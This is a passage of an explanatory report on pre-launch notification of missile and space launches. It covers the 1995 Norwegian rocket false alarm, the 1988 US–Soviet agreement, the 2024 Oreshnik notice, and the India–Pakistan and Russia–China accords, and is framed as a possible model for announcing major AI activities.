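# Advance Notice of Missile and Space Launches, and Its Use as a Model for Announcing Major AI Activities

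## Why a missile test needs announcing

A pre-launch notification is a message in which one state tells others when and where it will launch a long-range missile or space rocket. Its main purpose is to keep those watching for a nuclear attack from mistaking a test for one. The 1988 US–Soviet launch notification agreement, which still operates between the United States and Russia, covers land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). India and Pakistan have their own agreement, as do Russia and China. The Hague Code of Conduct, a politically binding text that 145 states have joined, covers both missile and space launches. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a Pacific Forum study, that the danger of a mistake is growing because more countries and companies launch rockets and no arms control treaty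 now binds the United States and Russia. Governments that want to tell one another about major AI activities can draw on this practice, but how much of it they can use depends on what each kind of notice is for.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

At 06:24 GMT on 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off Norway's northwest coast, to study the northern lights. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was 21 metres long and weighed about six tons (Higgins, 1995, *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, *The Independent*). It flew north for 23 minutes, reached a height of about 1,500 km and fell into the sea. Norway had launched more than 600 scientific rockets before, but none as big. This one came into view of a Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and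 nuclear weapons incidents*, working paper).

The radar operators could measure the rocket's height and speed, but the radar's resolution was too low to show what it was. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) used physics to explain why the track resembled that of a Trident, the missile that American submarines carry. The Black Brant dropped its first two stages below the radar's horizon. The third stage also burned out there, but momentum carried its empty casing into view, where it trailed the rest of the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage trails the missile. The fourth stage then matched the speed and height of a Trident's second stage under power, and the nosecone came off at about the height where a Trident sheds its own. Although the rocket was heading away from Russia, it crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow,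 and a nuclear warhead that exploded high on that path could have blinded Russia's radars just before a larger attack.

Five weeks earlier, on 21 December 1994, Norway's foreign ministry had sent a note to every embassy in Oslo. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005), Podvig's research website, later published the text. The ministry named the Black Brant XII and its four stages, and gave the coordinates of the areas where each stage would fall. It set a launch window of five in the morning to noon local time on each of the 27 days from 15 January to 10 February, and the day would depend on scientific conditions. The ministry asked the embassies to pass the information to their national authorities and said no reply was necessary, so it could not learn from the exchange whether the note had reached any radar operators.

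The note stopped somewhere inside the Russian state, and no published account identifies the office. In 2005 Podvig suggested that either the bureaucracy lost the letter or someone registered it without noticing that this rocket was far larger than the usual ones. By 2025 he thought it most likely that the radar operators, and perhaps the early-warning command centre above them, never received it. Even if they had, the letter would have been of limited use. On the day, Norway gave the exact time and place only to shipping, over VHF radio, and to regional air-traffic control, and neither channel was connected to missile warning.

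### How close it came

The radar raised an alarm, and word of it seems to have reached a command centre in Moscow. Accounts differ on what happened next. The alarming one comes mostly from a March 1998 article by David Hoffman of the *Washington Post*, which Roberts (1998) had printed in the Congressional Record as part of *NATO Expansion*, a speech to the US Senate. In Hoffman's telling, the radar crew remembered 1987, when a German teenager flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed in Red Square. They feared both being reprimanded for a false alarm and missing a real attack, so they reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. A duty general passed the report upward for much the same reason. The report then activated the three briefcases, called Cheget, that connect the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and President Boris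 Yeltsin followed the rocket's track while he spoke to the others by telephone.

According to Hoffman, a Russian president has about eight minutes to decide whether to strike back before enemy missiles land. Forden and his co-authors mention later reports that Russian leaders tracked the Black Brant for roughly ten minutes, until it was near the top of its flight, before ending the alert. If both figures are right, the alert lasted longer than the time available for a decision. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, made the strongest claim, calling the episode "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age".

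Podvig doubts most of this. He found no disinterested source who knew the system and would confirm that the briefcases were active on 25 January, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the next day. Yeltsin himself made the claim public on 26 January, while the war in Chechnya was making his army look weak. Higgins reported that within days some Western military observers in Moscow suspected he had invented the story.

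Podvig's weightier argument is that in peacetime the Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to issue what he calls a preliminary command, which opened the channels for sending an order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and only then could the leadership order a launch. No account of 1995 includes even the preliminary command. Podvig rated the danger three out of ten in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020).

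Not every sceptic agrees with Podvig on the facts. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the alert reached Yeltsin's briefcase, and that officials assessed the situation and stood the system down within minutes. Podvig himself put his name to a 2000 article that described Yeltsin as directly involved. The procedure Podvig describes is also the Soviet one. Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has allowed nuclear use if there is reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, though Podvig suspects that this is partly meant to keep an attacker guessing and that the basic practice has not changed.

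Accounts also differ on how far the alert spread through the forces. Hoffman wrote that the alert level rose throughout Russia's strategic forces, citing Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, who said those forces received a signal to increase their combat readiness. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that it was "not a full strategic alert", and Sokov passed on a report that the alert never reached the launch teams at missile bases.

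Podvig is still more convincing on the danger of a launch, because even forces at higher readiness would have needed the preliminary command and then an order to fire, and none of these accounts reports either. But a single research flight, on an ordinary morning with no crisis under way, looked enough like an attack to send a warning up the chain of command. Theodore Postol, the MIT physicist who wrote with Forden and Podvig in 2000, told Hoffman he was troubled by the thought of the same thing happening at a time of high tension.

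### From launch to warning

An early-warning system consists of satellites and radars. The satellites detect a launch first, from the infrared light given off by the missile's hot exhaust. According to Forden and colleagues, the American satellites of the 1990s used wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide in the lower atmosphere absorb, which removed most of the sunlight reflected by clouds. They therefore could not see a missile until it reached a height of 10 to 15 km, about one minute into a flight of 25 to 30 minutes. The sensor swept the whole visible face of the Earth every ten seconds, and operators discarded bright spots that had not moved between sweeps, since a real missile would have moved.

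Ground radars detect a missile second, because it must first rise above their horizon. They measure its height, speed and course, which infrared sensors cannot do well, and a computer can use these measurements to work out where it will come down. Radar alone gave the Soviet Union perhaps 15 minutes of warning. The satellites it brought into service in the early 1980s might have doubled that.

How much of this time a leader has depends on where the missile is launched. An ICBM takes less than thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. In *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*, Lewis subtracts the time American crews need to carry out a launch, two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for SLBMs. That leaves 18 to 28 minutes at most, and warning crews must still detect, assess and report the attack in that time. Submarines can launch from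 closer. Forden and his co-authors calculated in 2000 that a Trident launched from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after radar detected it, and that one launched from the Pacific could arrive without warning through a gap in Russia's radar coverage. Russia has improved its warning system since then, but specialists disagree about how much. In Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022), Podvig and Postol gave different opinions of its newer satellites.

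A harmless launch can look like an attack because of what the sensors measure. A space launch vehicle, a rocket that carries a payload to space, leaves a hot plume and climbs fast through the upper atmosphere, as a missile does. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) quotes General Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded Russia's radar forces in 1995, as saying afterwards that a civilian and a nuclear missile "look practically the same" early in flight. A test missile is even harder to tell from an attack, because it is the weapon itself with instruments in place of a warhead. Its course eventually shows where it is going, but that takes minutes, and there are few to spare.

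So the crews rely on context. Blair told Frontline's *Russian Roulette* that any unidentified launch from the Norwegian or Barents Sea worries the Russian military because Trident submarines patrol there. Context can also reassure people. In September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false partly because nobody would start a war with only five. In 1995 the Russian satellites watching the American missile fields detected no launches, which Forden and his co-authors believe is why the leadership did not mistake the rocket for the start of an attack. An advance notice supplies such context before the sensors pick up anything.

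Advance notice can prevent a false alarm only when there is a real launch to announce. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four alarms. In 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a live American computer. In 1980, a faulty chip filled American displays with random numbers of missiles. The third alarm, in 1983, he traces to sunlight on high clouds, and the fourth was caused by the Norwegian rocket. The first three involved no launch, so there was nothing to announce. Checks of the raw satellite and radar data ended the two American alarms. Notices remove one cause of error, and the others call for better sensors and calm judgment.

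### What a notice is for

Pre-launch notification is a confidence-building measure, a step that makes a state's actions easier for others to predict and less likely to be misread. Such measures usually stop short of limiting arms. A state that agrees to give notice can still test as many missiles as it likes, provided that it announces them, which makes notification easier to accept than an arms limit. It is also easier to check. Inspectors may have to count warheads to verify a limit on them, but a state can compare a launch notice with what its own satellites and radars detect. This equipment, which arms control treaties call national technical means, can also detect unannounced launches. A treaty can include both limits and notices. START I, the 1991 US–Soviet agreement that cut long-range nuclear forces, also required each side to announce its missile flight tests.

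The word "notice" covers messages with three different purposes. One is to prevent a false alarm. To do this, the message must reach the duty crew of a warning centre before the launch, with details they can match against a track on a screen: the launch site, the time, the area of impact, and preferably the type of rocket. Norway's note contained most of these details, but it did not get all the way along its route, which ran from a ministry to an embassy to a capital and then, supposedly, to a radar station.

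Notices are also meant to show good faith, and for that the habit of announcing matters more than the details of any single message. The head of the Andøya range told Higgins that it had no secrets and not even a fence, and a Russian scientist was there on the day of the launch. A missing notice quickly raises suspicion. The day after the launch, Yeltsin wondered aloud whether someone had wanted to test Russia's defences.

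Forden and his co-authors objected to a proposal to send American warning data to Moscow because Russian leaders might not believe that the United States would send accurate data while launching a surprise attack. Launch notices raise the same doubt. The size of a disarming attack partly answers it, because a false notice could disguise one missile but hardly the hundreds needed, and the receiver's own sensors would reveal the difference. But a false notice could disguise a single high-altitude shot meant to blind the radars, which is what the Black Brant seemed to be. A notice alone cannot rule that out, so it has to be read together with satellite data and some knowledge of how the sender usually behaves.

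Ordinary public warnings serve only the remaining purpose, which is to keep ships and aircraft out of the way. States issue a NOTAM to warn pilots of a hazard, under rules set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, and broadcast NAVAREA warnings to ships under a parallel system. The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea required the two navies to give such warnings three to five days before dangerous activities on the high seas. Pilots and captains need to know which area to avoid and when. They don't need to know why, and the issuing state doesn't have to tell them, according to a history of launch notices on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. The hazard may be a missile test, a naval gunnery exercise or a falling rocket stage.

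Alberque and colleagues treat these warnings as a type of pre-launch notification, though they fit the term only loosely. An analyst with enough time may be able to infer a missile test from the position of the closed areas, but a warning crew has only a few minutes and may never see the message, since NOTAMs go to airlines and air-traffic controllers. A NOTAM is also little evidence of good faith, because a state has a duty to issue one for everyone's safety, whatever it is testing and why. Norway also put a NOTAM on the international aviation network before the 1995 launch, but it did not prevent the alarm.

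Older agreements between Washington and Moscow also left gaps. A 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental war required notice only of missiles that would fly beyond the launching country's territory towards the other country. SALT II, an arms limitation treaty that never took effect, would have required notice of some ICBM launches but no SLBM launches. Later arrangements for missile and space launches differ in who announces what, and several are not legally binding.

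| Year | Instrument | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | US–Soviet accidents measures agreement | Planned missile launches beyond national territory towards the other side |
| 1972 | US–Soviet incidents at sea agreement | Warnings to aircraft and ships of hazards on the high seas |
| 1988 | US–Soviet launch notification agreement | Every ICBM and SLBM launch, at least 24 hours ahead |
| 1991 | START I | ICBM and SLBM flight tests, with details of their radio signals |
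| 2000 | US–Russian joint warning centre | Shared data on launches; the centre never opened |
| 2002 | Hague Code of Conduct | Ballistic missile and space launches, by political commitment |
| 2005 | India–Pakistan agreement | Ballistic missile flight tests |
| 2008 | EU draft code of conduct for space, first version | Voluntary notices and rules for activities in space; never adopted |
| 2009 | Russia–China agreement | Launches of ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles |
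| 2013 | UN expert report on space | Recommended transparency and confidence-building measures (TCBMs) |

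## The 1988 US–Soviet launch notification agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their launch notification agreement in Moscow on 31 May 1988. It has six short articles and was the first agreement to cover every ICBM and SLBM launch by either country, regardless of the missile's direction. Earlier agreements covered only some launches, and the 1988 text is easiest to understand as a way to fill those gaps.

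### Partial duties, 1971 to 1979

The 1971 accidents measures agreement grew out of the first talks on limiting strategic arms. According to Alberque and colleagues, the Soviet side wanted safeguards against unauthorised launches, joint action against an attack by a third country, and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. The Americans proposed a narrower agreement to send messages about nuclear accidents, interference with warning systems, and missile launches in the other side's direction. The final text stayed close to the American list. Two of its articles cover unplanned events, such as an unexplained nuclear incident or signs that someone is jamming a warning system, and require a message afterwards. Only Article 4, which covers launches that leave national territory towards the other party, requires a message beforehand.

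That condition excluded many tests. A Soviet missile fired from the west of the country to the Kamchatka peninsula, on the Pacific coast, never left Soviet territory, so Moscow could test it without notifying Washington and still comply with the agreement.

The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea addressed a different problem, harassment between Soviet and American ships and aircraft. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber had crashed while flying dangerously low past the American carrier *Essex*. The agreement provided for warnings to pilots and sailors about many hazards in international waters, including falling missiles, but it did not mention missiles specifically.

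SALT II, signed in 1979, would have gone further. Its Article XVI required notice "well in advance" of multiple ICBM launches and of any single ICBM launch that would leave national territory. A single launch within national territory still needed no notice, and the treaty had no notification rule for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). Alberque and colleagues describe the clause as covering SLBMs too, but the State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, which gives the 1988 text with a short official history, states that it did not. President Carter withdrew SALT II from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

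### Taking the notice rule out of START

In November 1982 President Reagan proposed that each side announce all its test launches of ICBMs, SLBMs and land-based intermediate-range missiles, regardless of direction. Alberque and colleagues write that the Soviets refused to consider such measures outside a finished arms treaty. The START talks, which were meant to produce that treaty, broke off in December 1983 over intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and the notice proposal also stalled.

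By the spring of 1988 the START talks had resumed, and the two delegations had written very similar language for the notice rule into the joint draft in Geneva. The rest of the treaty would take three more years to finish. According to a White House statement of 31 May 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988), the two sides made a separate agreement on notice because their language was already so close. At a foreign ministers' meeting in mid-May, the United States suggested taking the provision out of START and agreeing on it at once. The American negotiator handed over a draft, and on Sunday 29 May the Soviets accepted the idea and returned a similar draft. Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the finished text two days later, during the Moscow summit.

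The 1988 agreement was separate from the START treaties, so its notice rule did not expire with them. START I expired in 2009, and New START, which replaced it, expired in February 2026.

Reagan's 1982 proposal included intermediate-range missiles, but the 1988 agreement does not. The likely reason is that both countries were about to destroy their land-based missiles of that class under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, so there would have been no launches left to announce. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, and the omission began to matter in 2024, when Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine.

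### What the text requires

Article I requires each party to notify the other at least 24 hours before launching an ICBM or SLBM, giving the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The duty covers "any launch", including single launches and launches that stay inside national territory, which closes gaps in the 1970s agreements. The White House statement mentions testing, training and checks on reliability as the usual reasons for such launches, but the duty applies whatever the reason. It does not cover shorter-range missiles, cruise missiles or space launch vehicles. Alberque and colleagues write that Washington and Moscow exchange notices of space launches in keeping with this agreement, which would go beyond what its text requires.

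Under Article II, a notice is valid for four days, counted from the launch date it names. The sender need not send another message if the launch is postponed within those four days or cancelled. Tests are often delayed by weather or technical faults, so the rule saves both sides from sending repeated corrections.

Article III sets out how precisely a notification must describe the launch and impact areas. For a launch from land, the sender names the launch area. For a launch from a submarine, the sender need only name a body of water, such as a sea or bay, or a quadrant of the ocean, meaning a 90-degree sector covering about a quarter of it. This vagueness presumably protects the submarine, whose safety depends on its location staying secret. The sender must use coordinates to define the impact area, giving either its corner points or the centre and radius of a circle, but may make the area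 as large as it likes.

Article IV provides for consultations "as mutually agreed" on how the agreement is working and on possible amendments, so neither side can force a meeting. Article V leaves other agreements unchanged. Under Article VI, the agreement took effect on signature and has no end date, but either party can withdraw on 12 months' written notice.

A notice under the agreement needs few details and can leave out the hour of launch, the type of missile, the number of warheads and the course. Norway's 1995 note about its research rocket gave the rocket's name and stages, which is more than the United States and Russia must tell each other about a nuclear missile.

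### One notice, from Washington to Moscow

Under the agreement, every notice goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Members of Congress had proposed similar centers in the early 1980s, and in 1983 a working group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner argued for "crisis control centres" that could exchange notices in ordinary times and offer a reliable channel in an emergency. In September 1987 the two governments agreed on a simpler arrangement, in which each would run an office in its own capital to transmit notices. Max Friedersdorf, the American representative at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, circulated the text of the 1987 agreement and its two protocols the following spring. *Letter dated 8 March 1988* (Friedersdorf, 1988) shows how the link was to work.

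In a hypothetical case, the US Air Force plans to launch a Minuteman III, an American ICBM, from Vandenberg in California on Tuesday 9 March, with the Marshall Islands as its target area. The notice would need to include very little information.

| Item | What the 1988 text requires | The invented notice |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The planned date | 9 March |
| Launch area | The area, for a launch from land | Vandenberg, California |
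| Impact area | Coordinates of the boundary, or a centre and radius | A circle of 100 km radius around 9° N, 167° E |
| Hour, missile type, number of warheads | Nothing | Left out |

The Air Force passes these details to the American centre, which is part of the State Department. Each government staffs and runs its centre as it thinks fit, so this step is a domestic matter. On Friday 5 March an officer at the centre enters the details in a format agreed by the two sides. The 24-hour rule would have allowed the officer to wait until Monday.

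The steps that follow use the equipment the 1987 protocol specified. The officer first contacts Moscow on the orderwire, a typed channel alongside the fax line, so that the operators are ready for the message. A printer records what they type. The officer then faxes the notice in English, since each side sends in its own language. Before transmission, a security device mixes the message with random data from a floppy disk. The American embassy has already delivered the matching key material to the Russians, whose device uses it to recover the text. The signal travels between fax machines of the same make and model over one of two satellite circuits, one on the Western Intelsat system and the other on the Soviet Statsionar system.

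In Moscow the staff translate the notice and pass it on. If the four days include the planned launch date, the notice is valid until the end of Friday 12 March. When fog delays the launch to Thursday, the Washington centre sends no new notice. If the Air Force needs to wait until the following week, the centre has to send a new notice at least 24 hours before the launch.

No agreement governs the last step, from the Moscow centre to the crews who watch the radar screens. Norway's note was lost somewhere in that step in 1995. But Norway wrote to an embassy, which had many other letters to deal with, whereas handling such messages is the centres' main job. The centres also get regular practice, and the 1987 agreement requires their representatives to meet at least once a year.

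At first, the centres were assigned only the missile notices required by the 1971 and 1972 agreements, not those under the 1988 agreement. But the two governments had kept the right to add duties, and over time they sent most of their arms control notices through the centres. The American office still has no statute of its own. A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 8086, would write it into law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

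### What START I added and what lapsed

START I, signed in 1991, kept the basic notice requirement and added to it. It applied to any flight test of an ICBM or SLBM, including one used to carry an object into the upper atmosphere or space. The 1988 wording arguably covered such flights already, since a retired ICBM carrying a satellite is still an ICBM, but START I made this explicit. The notifying country also had to name the type of missile.

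The largest addition concerned telemetry, the measurements a missile broadcasts or records in flight, including velocity, acceleration and the performance of each stage. Engineers use telemetry to find out whether the missile worked, and an outsider who can read the signal learns much the same. START I therefore required the notifying country to state the broadcast frequencies, the type of modulation (how the signal carries the data), and whether the test would use encryption or encapsulation, two methods of keeping the data from the other side. The treaty normally banned both methods, with a few exceptions.

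These details mainly helped each side verify arms limits, by checking that the other's missiles were what the treaty declared them to be. They do little to prevent a false alarm. A radar crew with only minutes to assess a launch has no use for a modulation type, though it could compare the missile type with the track on its screen.

Alberque and colleagues write that New START did not carry these provisions over and that they lapsed on 5 December 2009. This is too sweeping, because New START also provided for an exchange of telemetry, though only on an agreed number of launches, as the State Department pointed out in 2023 when it stopped sending any. That exchange ended with New START. Only the 1988 notice, with its date and two areas, remains.

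### The record since 2023

Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption to the agreement since 1988. Its hardest test came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 21 February 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. His foreign ministry promised the same day to keep exchanging notices of ICBM and SLBM launches under the 1988 agreement, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

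The United States responded on 1 June with what the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called lawful countermeasures. It stopped reporting the status and location of its missiles, withheld telemetry and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported that the United States kept sending notices under the 1988 agreement, and under a 1989 agreement that requires each side to announce one major exercise with heavy bombers a year at least 14 days ahead. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, then said in remarks carried by China Daily that Russia would send no notices under New START but would keep following the 1988 procedures, which would preserve "a certain level of transparency and predictability".

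Both governments cut back their cooperation in 2023 but chose to keep the 1988 agreement. Both were still testing missiles: in April, Russia launched what it called an advanced ICBM from Kapustin Yar, in the south of the country, and the United States launched a Minuteman III a week later. The Arms Control Association cited both launches in explaining why the notices mattered.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. A month later Ryabkov said the launch agreement was working, according to RIA Novosti's *Соглашение с США об уведомлениях о пусках ракет работает, заявил Рябков* (2026). In August the Russian foreign ministry dismissed an appeal by the United States and 40 other countries for at least a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches. According to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), the ministry did not consider the appeal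 addressed to Russia, because Russia already exchanges such notices with the United States.

Both statements come from one party to the agreement, and neither gives a date or a number of notices. Alberque and colleagues argue that the lack of accusations from either side indicates continued compliance since New START expired. Washington's record gives this argument some support, because it repeatedly and publicly accused Russia of breaking New START and had no obvious reason to keep quiet about missing launch notices. But officials could have resolved problems with late or careless notices in private.

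They also proposed checking whether the State Department's annual compliance report, due in April 2026, would still mention the agreement. Their study came out in May and still relied on the April 2025 edition, in which the department wrote that the 1988 and 1989 agreements "remain in force independent of New START". That is good evidence of the legal position, and of practice up to early 2025. Notices have probably continued since February 2026, but this has not been proven.

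### The Oreshnik notice

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro* (2024) reported that Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin spokesman, said Moscow had sent Washington an "automatic notification" 30 minutes before the launch. Sabrina Singh, the Pentagon's deputy press secretary, confirmed that the United States had received notice "briefly before the launch through nuclear risk reduction channels". Asked by a reporter whether that meant days, hours or minutes, she would not be more specific.

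Three days later Peskov argued that, because the Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile, no document had obliged Russia to warn the US (TASS, *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*).

He is right about the 1988 text, as long as the missile is correctly classified as intermediate-range. Singh also called it intermediate-range, though she added that Russia had based it on the design of the RS-26 Rubezh, an ICBM. If it had counted as an ICBM, the notice would have been more than 23 hours late. The only other agreement that might have required notice is the 1971 one, which covers launches in the direction of the other country, and a strike on Dnipro was not a launch toward the United States. The message fits best under a little-noticed article of the 1987 protocol, which allows either side to use the centres for other communications "as a display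 of good will".

Alberque and colleagues mention the Oreshnik notice alongside their evidence that Russia complies with the 1988 agreement. The notice, sent half an hour before the launch, is better evidence that the channel works. The agreement did not require it, so it cannot show whether Russia sends required notices on time.

The notice was still useful. According to the defence publisher Janes, Singh said early assessments of the missile had differed because intermediate-range and intercontinental missiles fly on similar high paths. An American warning crew could therefore have faced the same question as the Russian crew of 1995, with the added worry of an ongoing war. Thirty minutes is enough time to alert a crew if the centre passes the message on at once, but it leaves little time to ask Moscow anything. Because this launch was an attack, the notice could assure the United States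 only that the missile was not coming towards it.

### Cover for an attack

The Oreshnik case renews the worry that a false notice could hide an attack. The 1988 text lets a dishonest sender name a huge impact area, keep the launch window open for four days, and give a submarine's location only to within a quarter of an ocean. Alberque and colleagues report a similar worry about the agreement between India and Pakistan, which allows several launches in one window and so might let a state combine a test with a surprise attack.

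The impact coordinates are the best answer to the concern that a notice could disguise an attack. Radar operators can calculate where a missile will land, so a notice for the Marshall Islands would not disguise a missile heading for Moscow. The 1988 text also refers throughout to a single launch, so one notice could not account for a large attack. The plans of 2000, which were never carried out, would have let one notice cover several launches. Nothing in the 1988 agreement requires the receiving country to be less vigilant.

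The reply is weakest for submarines. An SLBM can arrive within about ten minutes after radar detects it, so a crew has very little time to discover that the missile is not following the announced path, and the announced launch area is too large to help them check. A stricter rule on submarine launch areas would make launches easier to match to their notices, but it would also make submarines easier to find, and navies are unlikely to accept that.

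### Secret notices, visible launches

Outsiders also cannot check any of this, because the 1987 protocol keeps everything that passes between the centres confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. They cannot compare the notices with the launches, and the public record consists of what officials choose to disclose.

The two governments themselves do not have this problem, because each can detect the other's launches with its own satellites and radars. If an ICBM is launched from Kapustin Yar and the American centre has received no notice, the United States knows at once that Russia has broken the agreement. But a notice with no launch after it does not prove a violation, because Article II lets the sender cancel without telling the other side.

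Secrecy may also help the exchange survive. Moscow can notify Washington in the middle of a war without having to defend the notice at home as a favour to an enemy, and neither side can easily use the other's messages for publicity. But secrecy disadvantages other countries. Ukraine's allies learned of the Oreshnik message from spokesmen. Other countries with early-warning systems receive nothing through this channel about American or Russian tests, so they depend on whatever notices the two powers send them separately.

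## Later two-country agreements and the joint warning centre that never opened

The 1988 agreement binds only the United States and Russia. Over the next two decades, India and Pakistan made their own launch notice agreement, as did Russia and China. Both pairs kept the core of the 1988 rule, a private message at least a day before a launch, and adapted the rest to their concerns about each other. The United States and Russia meanwhile planned a much larger project, a shared warning centre in Moscow, but never opened it.

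### India and Pakistan, 2005

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In February 1999, at Lahore, they promised to negotiate several measures to reduce the risk of war, including advance notice of ballistic missile tests. India produced a draft in June 2004, and the two governments signed the agreement in Islamabad on 3 October 2005. The signed text, published by the Indian Ministry of External Affairs as *Agreement Between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, has eleven short articles and a notice form.

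Each country must announce any flight test of a surface-to-surface ballistic missile of any range, launched from land or sea, at least three days before a five-day launch window opens. If Pakistan gives the minimum notice on a Monday, the window runs from Thursday through the following Monday.

The notice travels between the foreign ministries and the High Commissions, as Commonwealth countries call their embassies to one another. Norway's 1995 note took a similar route and got lost, though a standard form for a single purpose is easier to recognise than an occasional letter. The sender fills in only the names of the two governments and the dates of the window. The rest of the form is a printed statement that the launch site, impact area and planned path conform to Articles 5 and 6. It has no space for the type of missile, the launch site or any coordinates.

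The two countries can manage with so little information because Articles 5 and 6 keep tests away from the International Boundary and from the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. The launch site and the missile's path must be at least 40 km from both lines, and the impact area at least 75 km. (The Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing* (2012), an unsigned copy, gives 70 km for the impact area.) An Indian radar crew that has received a notice doesn't know where the Pakistani missile will land, but it knows that a missile heading for the border is not the announced test. The 1988 agreement has no such restriction, so an American or Russian missile may fly anywhere as long as the sender announces the impact area.

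Article 3 also requires a NOTAM for pilots and a NAVAREA warning for ships. These public warnings mark the danger areas. The private notice mentions the missile but not the location, so someone in the receiving country has to combine it with the public warnings.

According to Alberque and colleagues, the agreement does not cover cruise missiles, surface-to-air missiles or anti-satellite missiles, and it covers submarine-launched missiles only when they are tested on land or from a surfaced submarine. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that India tested two air-defence missiles on the day of the signing and that the agreement did not cover them. Article 2 refers to "flight tests" within one window, but the form announces "a flight test", so it is unclear whether a country that plans three launches in five days must give one notice or three.

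Alberque and colleagues describe compliance as patchy. Between 2022 and 2025, officials in both capitals told them of launches that the other side should have announced and did not, including ICBM and SLBM tests. An ICBM test clearly requires notice. The SLBM complaints are weaker evidence because, according to the study, the agreement doesn't cover tests from submerged submarines, so the other country may not have had to announce them. Few specific complaints have become public. One is about lateness. In the headline of an *Economic Times* report, linked from the Indian exam-preparation site Vajiram & Ravi, Pakistan urges India to comply with the "stipulated timeline" for missile tests.

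### The stray BrahMos

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which travelled more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace and crashed. Unlike a ballistic missile, which coasts for most of its flight, a cruise missile flies under engine power all the way to its target. According to Alberque and colleagues, India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the launch only 48 hours later, at a press conference. They call the incident one of the most serious recent crises between the two countries.

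They also mistakenly count it among the agreement's compliance problems, even though they accept in a footnote that cruise missile launches need no notice. Extending the agreement to cruise missiles could not have prevented the incident either, because nobody can give three days' notice of an accident.

But leaving out cruise missiles still caused a problem. Some Pakistani leaders maintain that the launch was a provocation or a test. India has no duty to announce its cruise missile tests, so it was reasonable to suspect an unannounced test, and Pakistan had no record of earlier notices to check that suspicion against. If India had been announcing such tests for years, an unannounced one would have seemed unlikely. Pakistan would then have been choosing between an accident and an attack, which would not have reassured it while the missile was in the air but would have left less to dispute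 afterwards.

A duty to explain an unplanned launch immediately would have helped more. A 2007 agreement between India and Pakistan covers accidents related to nuclear weapons, but it did not clearly apply to a conventional cruise missile. Their military operations chiefs had shared a hotline since the 1970s, but no rule obliged India to use it in such a case.

### Russia and China, 2009

Russia was interested in a notification agreement with China because most Chinese ICBM tests fly north or north-east, towards Russia. In April 2008 President Putin told President George W. Bush that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was working hard on one with Beijing. Russia and China signed an agreement on 13 October 2009. The Arms Control Association observed that, like the US–Soviet agreements, it was apparently meant to prevent an accidental nuclear exchange, at a time when China was improving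 the range of its ICBMs. Its preamble, however, refers to trust without mentioning nuclear war.

China and Russia must notify each other of certain launches of ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 km. China must notify Russia of launches towards the west, north-west, north or north-east, and Russia must notify China of launches towards the east, north-east, south or south-east. China therefore need not notify Russia of a missile fired south-east over the Pacific. Russia must notify China of a missile fired from the west of Russia to Kamchatka, although it comes nowhere near China, because it is launched in one of the listed directions. The 1971 US–Soviet rule did not cover flights of that sort.

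The 2,000 km minimum range is much lower than the 5,500 km at which a missile counts as intercontinental. In 2009 the lower minimum mainly affected China, because the INF Treaty still barred Russia from having land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. It has affected both countries in practice only since the treaty ended in 2019.

Space launches require notice whatever their direction. The agreement also covers launches by either country from another country's territory, which matters to Russia because it launches rockets from Baikonur in Kazakhstan.

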